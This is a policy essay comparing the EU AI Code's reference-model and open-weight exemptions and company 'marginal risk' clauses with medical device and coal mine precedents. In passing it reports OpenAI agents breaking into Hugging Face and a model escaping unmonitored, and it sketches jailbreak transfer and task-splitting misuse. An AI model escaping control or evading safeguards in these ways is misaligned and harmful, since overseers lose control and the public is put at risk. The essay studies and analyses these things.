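In 2018 the FDA proposed steering manufacturers towards predicates no more than ten years old, so that new devices would have to match modern ones. However, Everhart and colleagues found that devices citing older predicates had fewer recalls. This may be because old predicates are common among simple products that have hardly changed, so the finding is weak evidence for preferring old comparators in general.

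Since 2019, manufacturers of some well-understood types of device have been able to show that a product meets performance criteria set by the FDA, instead of testing it directly against a predicate. This avoids the choice between old and new predicates, and the criteria do not loosen each time a slightly worse device reaches the market.

Restricting the use of recalled devices as predicates has been harder. Yale Daily News (2023) reports that a 2012 bill on the subject failed in Congress. In 2023 the FDA published draft guidance that recommends choosing a predicate without unresolved safety problems or a design-related recall, but the guidance does not change which predicates the law allows.

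### The arithmetic of repeated comparison

Suppose an AI developer treats any increase in risk of up to 5% as immaterial. The Code gives no such figure, but the developer has to set some threshold. If the developer compares each new model with the previous one, and each is 5% riskier, the risk after *n* models is 1.05ⁿ times the original. Comparing every model with the first one keeps the limit at 1.05 times the original risk.

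| New models since the original | Highest risk if compared with the previous model | Highest risk if compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 2.08 | 1.05 |

In the blackout example, the original model adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a blackout. If attackers always use the newest model, the tenth model in the chain could add 1.63 points, but only 1.05 if it were compared directly with the original. Every comparison in the chain would have been accurate, as with the ten developers who each drained 5% of the remaining wetland.

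These are upper limits. Some new models will be safer than the last, and few will use the whole allowance. With a lower allowance, the total also grows much less, and ten steps of 2% raise the risk to only 1.22 times the original. But developers have a reason to use the allowance, because customers want more capable models and the exemption saves time.

### Whether a similar model can become a reference model

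The Code does not expressly prohibit chains of similar models. A model released after July 2025 can be a reference only if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". It is unclear whether a model meets that condition if its developer used the exemption to skip outside evaluators.

There is a reasonable argument that it does. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe or safer, so a developer whose model meets that condition has done everything the process required. The same sentence also exempts a developer that searched properly and found no qualified evaluators, and it would be odd if that developer's model could never be a reference.

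The argument against is stronger. If a reference model loses its status, Appendix 2.2 requires the developer of the newer model to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. The skipped work is therefore a part of the full process that the developer has not yet done. That wording applies only to similarly safe or safer models, so it does not penalise a developer that could not find evaluators. The stricter reading also serves the chapter's aim better.

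In the earlier example, the company skipped outside evaluation of Birch's cyber risk because Birch was worse at hacking than Alder. Suppose it now builds a third model, Cedar. On the stricter reading, it must compare Cedar's cyber risk with Alder's. It would probably do so anyway, since Alder solved 62% of the hacking tasks and Birch only 48%, and it is easier to score below 62% than below 48%. A chain of comparisons helps the company only when each model is slightly better than the last. If the company could ignore gains of 2 percentage points and always use its latest model as the reference, the tenth model after Alder could solve 82% of the tasks without any outside evaluation of its cyber risk.

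Outside evaluators did test Birch for loss of control, and it would be a sensible reference for Cedar on that risk if Cedar can also work unattended for days. The full-assessment condition is better applied to each risk separately, because Appendix 2.1 defines a reference model "with regard to a systemic risk". A very literal reading might still exclude Birch, because the process covers every risk and Birch skipped part of it for cyber offence.

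### What limits the drift

Even if the Code permits chains, it has a limit that the 510(k) route lacks, because developers must still check every model against their risk tiers. In METR's template, an example tier for cyber offence applies once a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose the original model can manage four-hour challenges and each successor can manage challenges 5% longer. The fourteenth successor would manage 7.9-hour challenges, and the fifteenth would reach the tier. The developer would then need the safeguards it had planned for that tier.

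This limit depends on the tiers, which the developer sets and can revise. Even if the tiers stay fixed, the drift can double the length of the challenges before it reaches a tier's boundary. The tiers also don't restore outside evaluation, so fourteen successors could go on sale without anyone outside the company having tested their cyber risk before release.

The safety margin slows the drift. If the developer would accept a 5% increase in risk and its tests could be wrong by 3 percentage points, it should accept a measured increase of no more than 2%. After ten such steps, the risk would be 1.22 times the original if the measurements are right on average, but 1.63 times if they are always 3 points too low. A margin equal to the accepted increase would rule out any measured increase. The margin must also reflect gaps in what the developer knows about the reference model, so it should be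 wider if that model had no outside evaluation.

The Code's wording also prevents some of the mixing of comparisons that occurred with medical devices. For a given risk, all the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than those of "the safe reference model", apart from minor increases. A developer therefore can't compare its model's programming score with one old model's and its planning score with another's.

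Outsiders would find it hard to notice a chain. The researchers who studied hip implants, meshes and recalls relied on public, though incomplete, FDA records, but a Signatory's choice of reference model may be known only to the AI Office. The AI Office could record which models each developer has used as references. It could also ask developers to run their current benchmarks on both the latest model and the last fully assessed one. The tests cost little to run, and a developer normally still has the older model's parameters.

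### When a reference model loses its status

The Code deals better than US device law with a comparator that turns out to be dangerous. In 1999 Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen, a mesh sling for treating incontinence. The FDA had cleared Ethicon's TVT sling a year earlier, partly by comparison with ProteGen, and the recall did not oblige Ethicon to justify TVT again. Under the Code, a model stops being a safe reference model as soon as there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. No regulator or court has to act first, although in practice the developer usually decides whether the grounds are reasonable.

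The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. Suppose criminals use Alder to attack a hospital. The company could compare Birch, which solved 48% of the hacking tasks, with an even older model that solved 55%, and Birch might qualify again. But Birch was made from Alder, so if the attack exploited a weakness that Birch shares, there would be reason to believe Birch was riskier than the older model, and the comparison would fail. The company would then have to bring in outside evaluators for cyber offence and give researchers access to Birch.

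Six months is more than enough time for this, since finding evaluators and having them run their tests should take about eight weeks. Birch can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the attack leads the company to find the model's risk unacceptable. In that case, the company must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing it.

If Cedar's reference is Birch and Birch's is Alder, it is unclear when the six months start for Cedar. The better view is that the same six months apply to every model whose safety was judged by comparison with Alder, directly or through others, because evidence against Alder is also a reason to doubt those models. The company might argue that Birch keeps its status until its own six months run out, which would give Cedar a year. By the same argument, the tenth model after Alder would have five years.

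## Comparing with a rival's less protected model

A safe reference model is usually the developer's own, because the developer must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Commitment 6 of the Code, which covers security, allows a comparison without either condition. It requires a Signatory to protect its models and their physical infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. But the text that Samwald and colleagues drafted exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download. The open-weight model need not be safe, and its developer need not have signed the Code.

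Several AI companies have included a broader version of this idea in their safety policies. Under these policies, a company may weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Both versions assume that a precaution achieves little when the same danger exists elsewhere.

### What the exemption removes

For a model that is not exempt, the Signatory names the attackers it intends to keep out, such as criminal hackers and dishonest employees, and adopts security measures to match. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it follows the Code, the company encrypts the parameters of unreleased models, limits and logs access to them, screens its staff, runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections, and has testers attack its defences. Commitment 6 would require none of this for an exempt model.

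Suppose an open-weight model called Elder solves 70% of the hacking tasks from the earlier example, on which Alder scored 62%. A criminal who steals Alder can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, but he can do the same with Elder, which is free and better at hacking, so the theft gains him almost nothing. Protecting Alder from theft would cost money and make hardly anyone safer.

The comparison is also fairly easy, because a company can download Elder, remove its safeguards and run both models through the same tasks.

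The exemption covers only Commitment 6. The developer must still assess the model's risks, apply safety mitigations and find the risks acceptable before release. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires adequate cybersecurity and makes no exception for models weaker than an open-weight one. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could decide that an exempt model still needs some protection.

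### When a weaker model is still worth stealing

Commitment 6 does not specify how to judge whether a model is "inferior". Appendix 2.2 compares models one risk at a time, requires benchmarks and adds a safety margin, while Commitment 6 includes none of these. Suppose Elder beats Birch at programming, hacking and general knowledge, but only Birch can work unattended for several days. Although Birch would be inferior on an average of all the tests, a thief who wanted a model to run a week-long attack would have good reason to steal Birch.

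A specialised model makes the problem worse. If a company trained a model heavily on virology and it was mediocre at everything else, dozens of open-weight models might beat its average score while none matched it at virology, the one ability that makes it dangerous. The stricter reading, that a model is exempt only if the open-weight model beats it at every ability relevant to a systemic risk, is better because an average would defeat the chapter's aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The words "at least one model" also suggest that a single open-weight model has to be better at all of these abilities, so a company could not point to one model for hacking and another for biology.

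Even a model that is worse at everything can be worth stealing for other reasons:

- **Cost.** Elder might need a rack of expensive processors, while the stolen model runs on a laptop. A criminal could then make many more attempts for the same money.
- **Training methods.** Parameters reveal a model's design, and a rival can train its own model on the stolen model's answers to copy its skills. An intruder who reaches the parameters may also find the training code and notes, which are useful for building something stronger.
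- **Attacks on related models.** In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues worked out prompts that defeated the safeguards of open-weight models, and found that many of them also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. A thief holding Alder's parameters could look for prompts that work on Birch, which the company made from Alder.
- **Tampering.** An intruder might alter a model instead of copying it, for example by training it to insert flaws into its customers' software. Those customers gain nothing from the existence of a better open-weight model.

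Tampering is the clearest gap, because the argument for the exemption is about what a thief could get elsewhere and doesn't apply to people who use the model he has altered.

The wording may also cover leaks. In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days somebody had posted the parameters online. If a thief posted the parameters of a company's best model today, every Signatory with a weaker model could stop applying Commitment 6 to that weaker model. This follows the rule's logic, because criminals would already have the better model, but it means that one company's security failure reduces the duties of other companies.

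The AI Office may not learn about any of this. Measure 7.3 requires a developer that uses the safe reference model exemption to justify it in the Model Report, but does not require the same for the open-weight exemption. A developer that described its security in the report would presumably have to explain why it had applied no security measures, but the Code does not specify what evidence the developer must provide.

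### How soon a model could become exempt

The exemption matters more if open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. In late 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated that open-weight models trailed by about a year. By October 2025 its estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, was about three months on average. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the gap at four to eight months. In early 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

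According to estimates published since October 2025, if the world's most advanced model were released in January, some open-weight model would surpass it between April and September. A less advanced model would be surpassed sooner, and might be exempt on the day of its release. Without the exemption, a Signatory would have to protect the model's parameters until it published or securely deleted them, which could take years.

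These estimates measure general ability, so they do not reliably indicate when a model becomes inferior in every dangerous field. Developers may also tune open-weight models to popular benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Some models would keep their protection much longer than eight months under the stricter reading of "inferior".

The exemption probably changes little for the largest companies, which keep old and new models in the same data centres and have commercial reasons to protect both. If one of them moved its older models to less secure storage, an intruder might use that storage to reach the rest of the network. Companies whose best model is less capable than the best open-weight model have the most to gain, because they could be exempt for everything they have released. But they would have to monitor the next model in training, since the security duty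 applies throughout development and would return as soon as that model overtook the open-weight one.

### The argument for releasing open weights

The idea that a model is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do became prominent in the debate over open-weight models. After publishing a model's parameters, a developer can't take them back, see how people use them or stop users from removing the safeguards. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues accepted this, but objected that many warnings about open models didn't compare them with anything. They proposed measuring how much open models add to the risk of misuse from closed models or older technology such as web search.

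In Kapoor and colleagues' six-step method, an analyst identifies a specific threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, gathers evidence of the additional risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. An analyst studying phishing, for example, would have to consider that criminals already write convincing emails and that spam filters judge the sender as well as the text. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons was not good enough to show how much risk open models added. They thought the added risk was clearer for fake intimate images, which people can make with open models on their own computers, out of reach of any company's filters.

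The finding that research was insufficient weakens both the case for banning open models and the claim that their marginal risk is small. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took a similar view in July 2024, when it advised the government to monitor open-weight models for now instead of restricting them.

Developers have since used the comparison to decide on releases. Before OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version of the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They found that this modified model might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier, which contributed to the release decision. They also compared it with a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for dangerous ability, so the decision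 did not rest only on what rivals had published.

Kapoor and colleagues used marginal risk to examine a model, and their method requires a good deal of work before anyone can call the added risk small. Commitment 6 uses a similar comparison to remove duties, and it needs only one step. The two arguments can also justify each other in a circle. A developer publishes an open-weight model because closed models with the same abilities already exist. Companies with weaker closed models may then stop guarding them because the open-weight model exists. Neither decision requires anyone to ask whether the abilities now available to everyone are acceptable.

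### Company policies that refer to competitors

Commitment 6 concerns theft, but some companies apply similar reasoning to the safeguards on models they sell, such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the safety frameworks that companies had published by October 2025. It found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a framework referred, openly or by implication, to the risk a model adds to that of competitors' models.

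| Company | Version | Decisive words | What another company's model can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | Safeguards |
| Anthropic | May 2025, since replaced | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security" | Security against theft, if the model lacks such capabilities |
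| Meta | February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | Whether the model counts as critically dangerous |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | "over and above currently available tools and information" | The assessment of the model's abilities |
| Amazon | February 2025 | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Possibly whether the model reaches a danger threshold |

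The six differ a good deal. Amazon's framework gives internet search as its example of an existing tool, so it may not refer to rival models. Microsoft's mentions open-weight models, but only as one factor in a wider assessment.

Google DeepMind's clause is the closest to Commitment 6 but is looser in two respects. A model qualifies if it is about as capable as the other model, whereas the Code requires it to be inferior. The other model also only has to be "publicly available", which could include one that people use through a website but whose parameters are secret. In that case, a thief would gain by stealing the first model's parameters, because he could not otherwise get the parameters of any model that good.

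Meta's wording goes furthest, because it affects how the danger is classified. Suppose two companies release models that could each help a terrorist group carry out the same attack. Removing one model would still leave the attack possible with the other, so on a literal reading neither model is critical, even though the attack would be impossible if neither existed. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

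OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change its own requirements, on these conditions:

- It must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
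- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

Under a less noticeable passage, when OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. Unlike the marginal-risk clause, this passage does not require OpenAI to acknowledge the comparison publicly or keep stronger safeguards than the rival. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI invoking that clause.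 The group only makes recommendations, while OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

### Revisions in 2026

Anthropic's position has changed the most. Under its first policy, in 2023, it would consider loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could consider loosening them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

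In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping its earlier pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Comparison with rivals, previously an exception that Anthropic might invoke, now helps determine whether the company pauses at all. Anthropic can still slow down voluntarily. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom, it has delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incident.

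OpenAI tightened its practices after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and introduced much wider monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023, although the marginal-risk clause was added only in the 2025 version.

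The August announcement does not mention the clause. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the Preparedness Framework to classify its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. No replacement appears to have followed, so the 2025 wording is probably still in force. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) showed the company moving the other way, holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards.

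OpenAI's framework for the EU Code has no clause about competitors. But when OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so that framework's clause about competitors could still influence models OpenAI sells in Europe. The EU framework does refer to the safe reference model exemption. OpenAI will not consider a six-monthly update of a Model Report necessary if the model is similarly safe or safer, so at least one Signatory has planned for the exemption.

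It is unclear whether the Code would allow a Signatory to weaken its safeguards because of a rival. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6 as permitting a comparison with open-weight models for security, but find the position on safety less clear. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. The text better supports the view that it would not, because a Signatory must justify how its criteria ensure that each risk is acceptable, and a rival's carelessness does not make a risk acceptable. However, Signatories write those criteria themselves, and one could try to define an acceptable risk as a small addition to the risk from existing models.

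### The companies' reasons

Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that if another developer had already created the danger, the extra risk from lowering Anthropic's own safeguards would be small. OpenAI defends its clause by arguing that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk in the world and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. Google DeepMind similarly claims that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

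This argument has some merit. A filter that blocks questions about software flaws also inconveniences people who repair them, and if criminals have all moved to another model, that may be its only remaining effect. Safeguards also take money and time, although no company gives competitive pressure as its reason. Williams and colleagues add that strict safeguards can also bring commercial benefits, such as customer trust.

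Other industries also compare risks, though not usually in this way. The European transport principle GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway using GAMAB would compare itself with good modern practice, whereas the clauses in AI frameworks allow a company to compare itself with a poorly protected competitor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

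### What a company has to get right

A company that relies on such a clause must establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues explain why each of these is hard to judge.

Companies struggle to measure their own models, as Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 showed. The Hugging Face break-in is a more serious example. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that can misjudge its own model is likely to do worse with a competitor's, which it knows mainly from announcements that may exaggerate.

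Judging a rival's safeguards is even harder, because companies keep some of them secret and others aren't visible from outside. One developer might remove dangerous material from the training data while another filters the model's answers, and the two methods could be equally effective. An outsider who saw no filter on the first model might conclude that it was unprotected.

To establish the effect on total risk, a company must decide how large an increase is "meaningful" and which safeguards it could relax without exceeding that amount. None of the frameworks explains how to make these decisions.

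If a company had an 80% chance of being right on each of the three judgements, and the errors were independent, it would be right on all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). It would probably also err towards seeing its competitors as careless, since a company under commercial pressure has an interest in believing that.

Much of this is easier with an open-weight model, because a company can test the model's abilities directly and can assume that a determined criminal will remove its safeguards. Commitment 6 therefore has a better basis than the company clauses, whatever its other faults.

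### Criminals who do not switch

Williams and colleagues argue that even if a company gets all its facts right, the risk of deliberate misuse would stay the same only if three further conditions held. Criminals would have to know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. In their brief, they rate the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely.

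A hypothetical example shows how much depends on whether criminals switch models. A well-known company's safeguards stop 90% of criminals who try to misuse its model, while those on a lesser-known rival's equally capable model stop only 50%. Out of 100 criminals, 70 use the well-known model because it is the only one they have heard of, and 30 use the rival's. The well-known company then lowers its safeguards so that they stop 60%.

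| | Criminals who succeed before | Criminals who succeed after |
|---|---|---|
| 70 use the well-known model, 30 the rival's | 7 + 15 = 22 | 28 + 15 = 43 |
| All 100 use the rival's model | 50 | 50 |

The change would make no difference if every criminal sought out the weakest protection, but it would nearly double the number who succeed if most of them stayed with the familiar product. The company would still meet one of OpenAI's conditions, because stopping 60% is more protective than stopping 50%. Only the condition about overall risk would rule out the change, and the company could not apply that condition without knowing how criminals choose between models.

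Switching can be difficult for technical reasons too. Someone used to a chatbot on a website may be unable to rent the hardware for a large open-weight model and install it. This difficulty matters less for Commitment 6, because a thief who steals a model's parameters also needs hardware and skill to run them.

Erik Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that using two models together can be more harmful than using either alone. A criminal can split a harmful task, using a strong model with good safeguards for the difficult parts that look innocent and a weak model with no safeguards for the easy parts that are openly harmful. If the strong model's developer relaxes its safeguards because the weak model has none, the criminal can use the strong model for more of the harmful work.

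### Accidents and loss of control

The argument fails more clearly for unintended harm. A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice would not have gone looking for a less protected model. The number of accidents depends on how many people use models with weak safeguards.

Suppose a company has 300 million users, and its safeguards keep the yearly rate of serious harm from bad medical advice to one in 10 million users. A rival with 100 million users has a rate of one in a million. The two companies cause 130 cases a year, 30 from the first and 100 from the second. If the first company lowers its safeguards to the rival's standard, its own cases rise to 300 and the total to 400. Williams and colleagues give suicide and other effects on mental health as further examples, and suggest that wider effects on society might grow with use in the same way.

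This comparison suits loss of control even less. If one inadequately protected model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2% if they are independent (1 − 0.99²). The models might also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because of what OpenAI did and did not have in place. Equally poor containment at another laboratory would have made a second break-in more likely without making OpenAI's own containment any less necessary.

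A comparison with a rival's model could therefore be useful for some of the four risks that every Signatory must examine and useless for others. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between criminals and a model acting on its own. A High ability in cybersecurity can require safeguards against both, but a rival's model could make only the safeguards against criminals less useful.

### How risk accumulates across companies

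Correct judgements by individual companies can still lower standards across the industry. Williams and colleagues describe how this can happen suddenly or gradually. In what they call a "race to the bottom", one careless company releases a powerful model and its competitors all weaken their safeguards to keep up, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent this, and it would help. If every company had made the same promise, none could be the first to relax its safeguards, and none could become less protective than the rival it was responding to. But they could all still weaken their safeguards a lot. If four companies stop 90% of attempted misuse and a newcomer stops 40%, each of the four could go down to 41% and keep the promise. The promise is weaker still when the other model is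 open-weight, because users can remove that model's safeguards, and almost any protection is better than none.

Risk can rise by the gradual route, which the brief compares to a frog in slowly warming water, even if no company is careless. Each developer makes a small change and correctly judges that it adds little risk, but the next developer starts from a slightly higher level. Suppose the yearly chance of a regional blackout is 5%, and five companies relax their safeguards one after another, each raising the current chance by 4%. No company adds more than about a quarter of a percentage point, but after the fifth the chance is 6.1% (5 × 1.04⁵). If the public would tolerate at most 5.5%, the third company exceeds the limit, though its own assessment would show only a rise from 5.4% to 5.6%.

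The repeated comparisons described earlier involved one developer's successive models, so a regulator could ask for a comparison with the first. Here the increases come from different companies, and none of them has the information to calculate the total. The EIA Directive addresses this problem by requiring a road's developer to count the effects of other existing and approved projects. None of the company clauses requires anything similar. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that comparisons with other models could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that companies harmonise their practices.

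If every company publicly announced its adjustments, as OpenAI has promised to do, the AI Office or another public body could keep a list and estimate their combined effect. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any so far.

A company might also be legally liable for harm even if it added little to the total. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spent time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause his cancer. Avoiding any one mine would not have prevented his illness, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable. An AI company that had introduced a safeguard and later removed it would be in an even weaker position, because it could hardly claim not to have foreseen the danger.

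### Shared standards instead of comparisons

OpenAI has since proposed a different solution to the problem its clause addresses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for industry-wide standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive level of ability, according to a summary of their post in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They want common standards partly so that more careful companies are not at a competitive disadvantage. With a common minimum, a company would have less reason to lower its safeguards in response to a rival.

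The proposal does not settle who would enforce the standards. It also shows how far companies are from being able to make the comparisons their frameworks allow. OpenAI suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures.

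OpenAI also cites its decision in September to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models as an example of a safety decision it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It says the pause hurt it competitively. The marginal-risk clause applies only if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer lacks comparable safeguards, which would be difficult without knowing what standards others apply.

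## Coal mines and the claim that others would supply the coal anyway

An AI company that lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker assumes that criminals would otherwise use the rival's model. Mining companies similarly argue that if an authority refuses a new coal mine, steelworks and power stations will buy their coal elsewhere and the climate will gain nothing. This is the substitution argument, that refusing or restricting one source changes nothing because another would take its place. Courts in the United States, Australia and England have rejected it, mainly because the side relying on it had not shown how much other coal would stay in the ground if the mine opened.

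### How much coal a new mine adds

Suppose a mine produces 3 million tonnes of coal a year, and burning each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂), for a total of 7.2 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. If all of this coal replaces coal that other mines would have sold, burning it adds no CO₂ overall. If only 60% does, the world burns an extra 1.2 million tonnes of coal a year and releases about 2.9 million tonnes more CO₂.

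| Share of the mine's coal that replaces other coal | Extra coal burned (million tonnes a year) | Extra CO₂ (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 0% | 3.0 | 7.2 |

The substitution share depends on how other mines and buyers respond to price. Suppose the world market is 1,000 million tonnes a year. When the price falls by 1%, other mines cut their output by 0.6% (6 million tonnes) and buyers take 0.4% more (4 million tonnes). Adding 10 million tonnes of new coal would therefore lower the price by 1%, and the mine's 3 million tonnes lower it by 0.3%. Other mines then produce 1.8 million tonnes less and buyers burn 1.2 million tonnes more, so the substitution share is 1.8 ÷ 3, or 60%.

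In general, the share of a mine's coal that others would supply anyway is *s* ÷ (*s* + *d*), where a 1% rise in price leads other mines to increase their output by *s*% and buyers to cut their purchases by *d*%. Substitution is complete only if buyers ignore the price (*d* = 0) or other mines can change their output without limit at the same price.

The formula does not include the size of the mine, although developers often argue that their mine is too small to affect the world price. A price fall of 0.3%, or 60 cents on coal at $200 a tonne, is too small for most buyers to notice, but it adds 1.2 million tonnes to consumption across the whole market.

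### Four leases in Wyoming

The Bureau of Land Management, a US federal agency, approved four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the lives of two mines, one by about four years and the other by about nine. Together the mines produced 230 million US tons a year, about a fifth of the country's coal. Power stations burning that coal would release about 382 million tons of CO₂ a year, equivalent to roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008.

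US law required the Bureau to compare the leases with a "no action" alternative, much as the EIA Directive requires an outline of the future without the project. The Bureau found no appreciable difference in national emissions between the two. It reasoned that a growing population would need more electricity, that coal would remain the largest source of it, and that many other mines could supply the coal. The environmental groups WildEarth Guardians and the Sierra Club sued.

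In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, Briscoe (2017) held for a federal appeal court that the Bureau's assumption of perfect substitution was "arbitrary and capricious", a legal ground on which US courts overturn agency decisions. The Bureau had no figures on the country's coal reserves, how fast other mines could dig them, or the difference in price. Without extra imports, other mines would have had to raise their output by about a quarter to replace the lost coal.

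The court would have rejected the assumption even if the Bureau had held more data, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. The Bureau had predicted that the replacement coal would be "more costly", but it did not consider that power companies might then buy less. One of its main sources, a 2008 forecast by the US Energy Information Administration, included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more than expected in 2030 and the country burned 16% less of it, partly because power companies switched to gas, nuclear and renewable energy.

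The Bureau replied that rising demand for electricity would outweigh any effect of price. The comparison is still flawed, because the leases can increase coal use even if it would also rise without them. If national coal use would grow by 10% with the leases and by 7% without them, the leases add the difference. Judging a road's pollution by whether the river gets cleaner overall is a similar mistake.

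On appeal, Wyoming made a better argument, that replacement coal would come from the same region at the same low cost. Briscoe rejected it because the Bureau had never given that reason and had written only about replacement coal from elsewhere. An authority that relies on substitution therefore needs evidence for it when it makes its decision, and its lawyers cannot supply a new theory afterwards.

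The court did not estimate how much of the coal other mines would replace, and it did not require the Bureau to use the government's energy model, which the groups had not asked for during the consultation. It ordered the Bureau to revise its reports but left the leases in force, and companies had already started mining under three of them.

### Burning the fuel as an effect of extracting it

Substitution matters in an EIA only if the assessment counts the emissions from burning the fuel. When Surrey County Council, in southern England, approved six oil wells at Horse Hill, it counted only the greenhouse gases released at the well site during the 20-year project.

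The UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two, in the case known as *Finch*, that the approval was unlawful. According to the Court's *Press Summary* (2024), the majority held that the emissions were effects of the project because people would inevitably burn the oil and the council could readily estimate the amount emitted. It did not matter that the oil would be burned elsewhere, since greenhouse gases have the same effect on the climate wherever they are released. The majority distinguished oil from steel, which has so many uses that an authority might reasonably decide it could not meaningfully estimate the later emissions.

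Lord Sales, dissenting, argued that national governments deal with such emissions through policy and that a local council should not make its own decisions about them. The majority answered that national policy can influence whether a council approves a project but does not excuse the council from finding out the project's effects. The council could still have approved the wells after assessing their effects.

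Cornerstone Barristers' *Finch vs Surrey County Council* (2024) reports the majority's view that other producers do not make up for oil left in the ground. Solicitors Journal's *Finch vs Surrey County Council* reports a weaker version, that leaving the oil there "does not necessarily lead to" more production elsewhere. Either version rules out assuming full substitution without evidence.

Other European courts have reached similar conclusions about emissions from burning extracted fuel. The Climate Litigation Database's *R (Finch on behalf of the Weald Action Group & Others)* records that the majority cited an Oslo court's decision that a Norwegian assessment should have covered these emissions. In May 2025 the EFTA Court, which interprets the EIA Directive for Norway, held that emissions from burning extracted oil and gas are effects of the extraction project.

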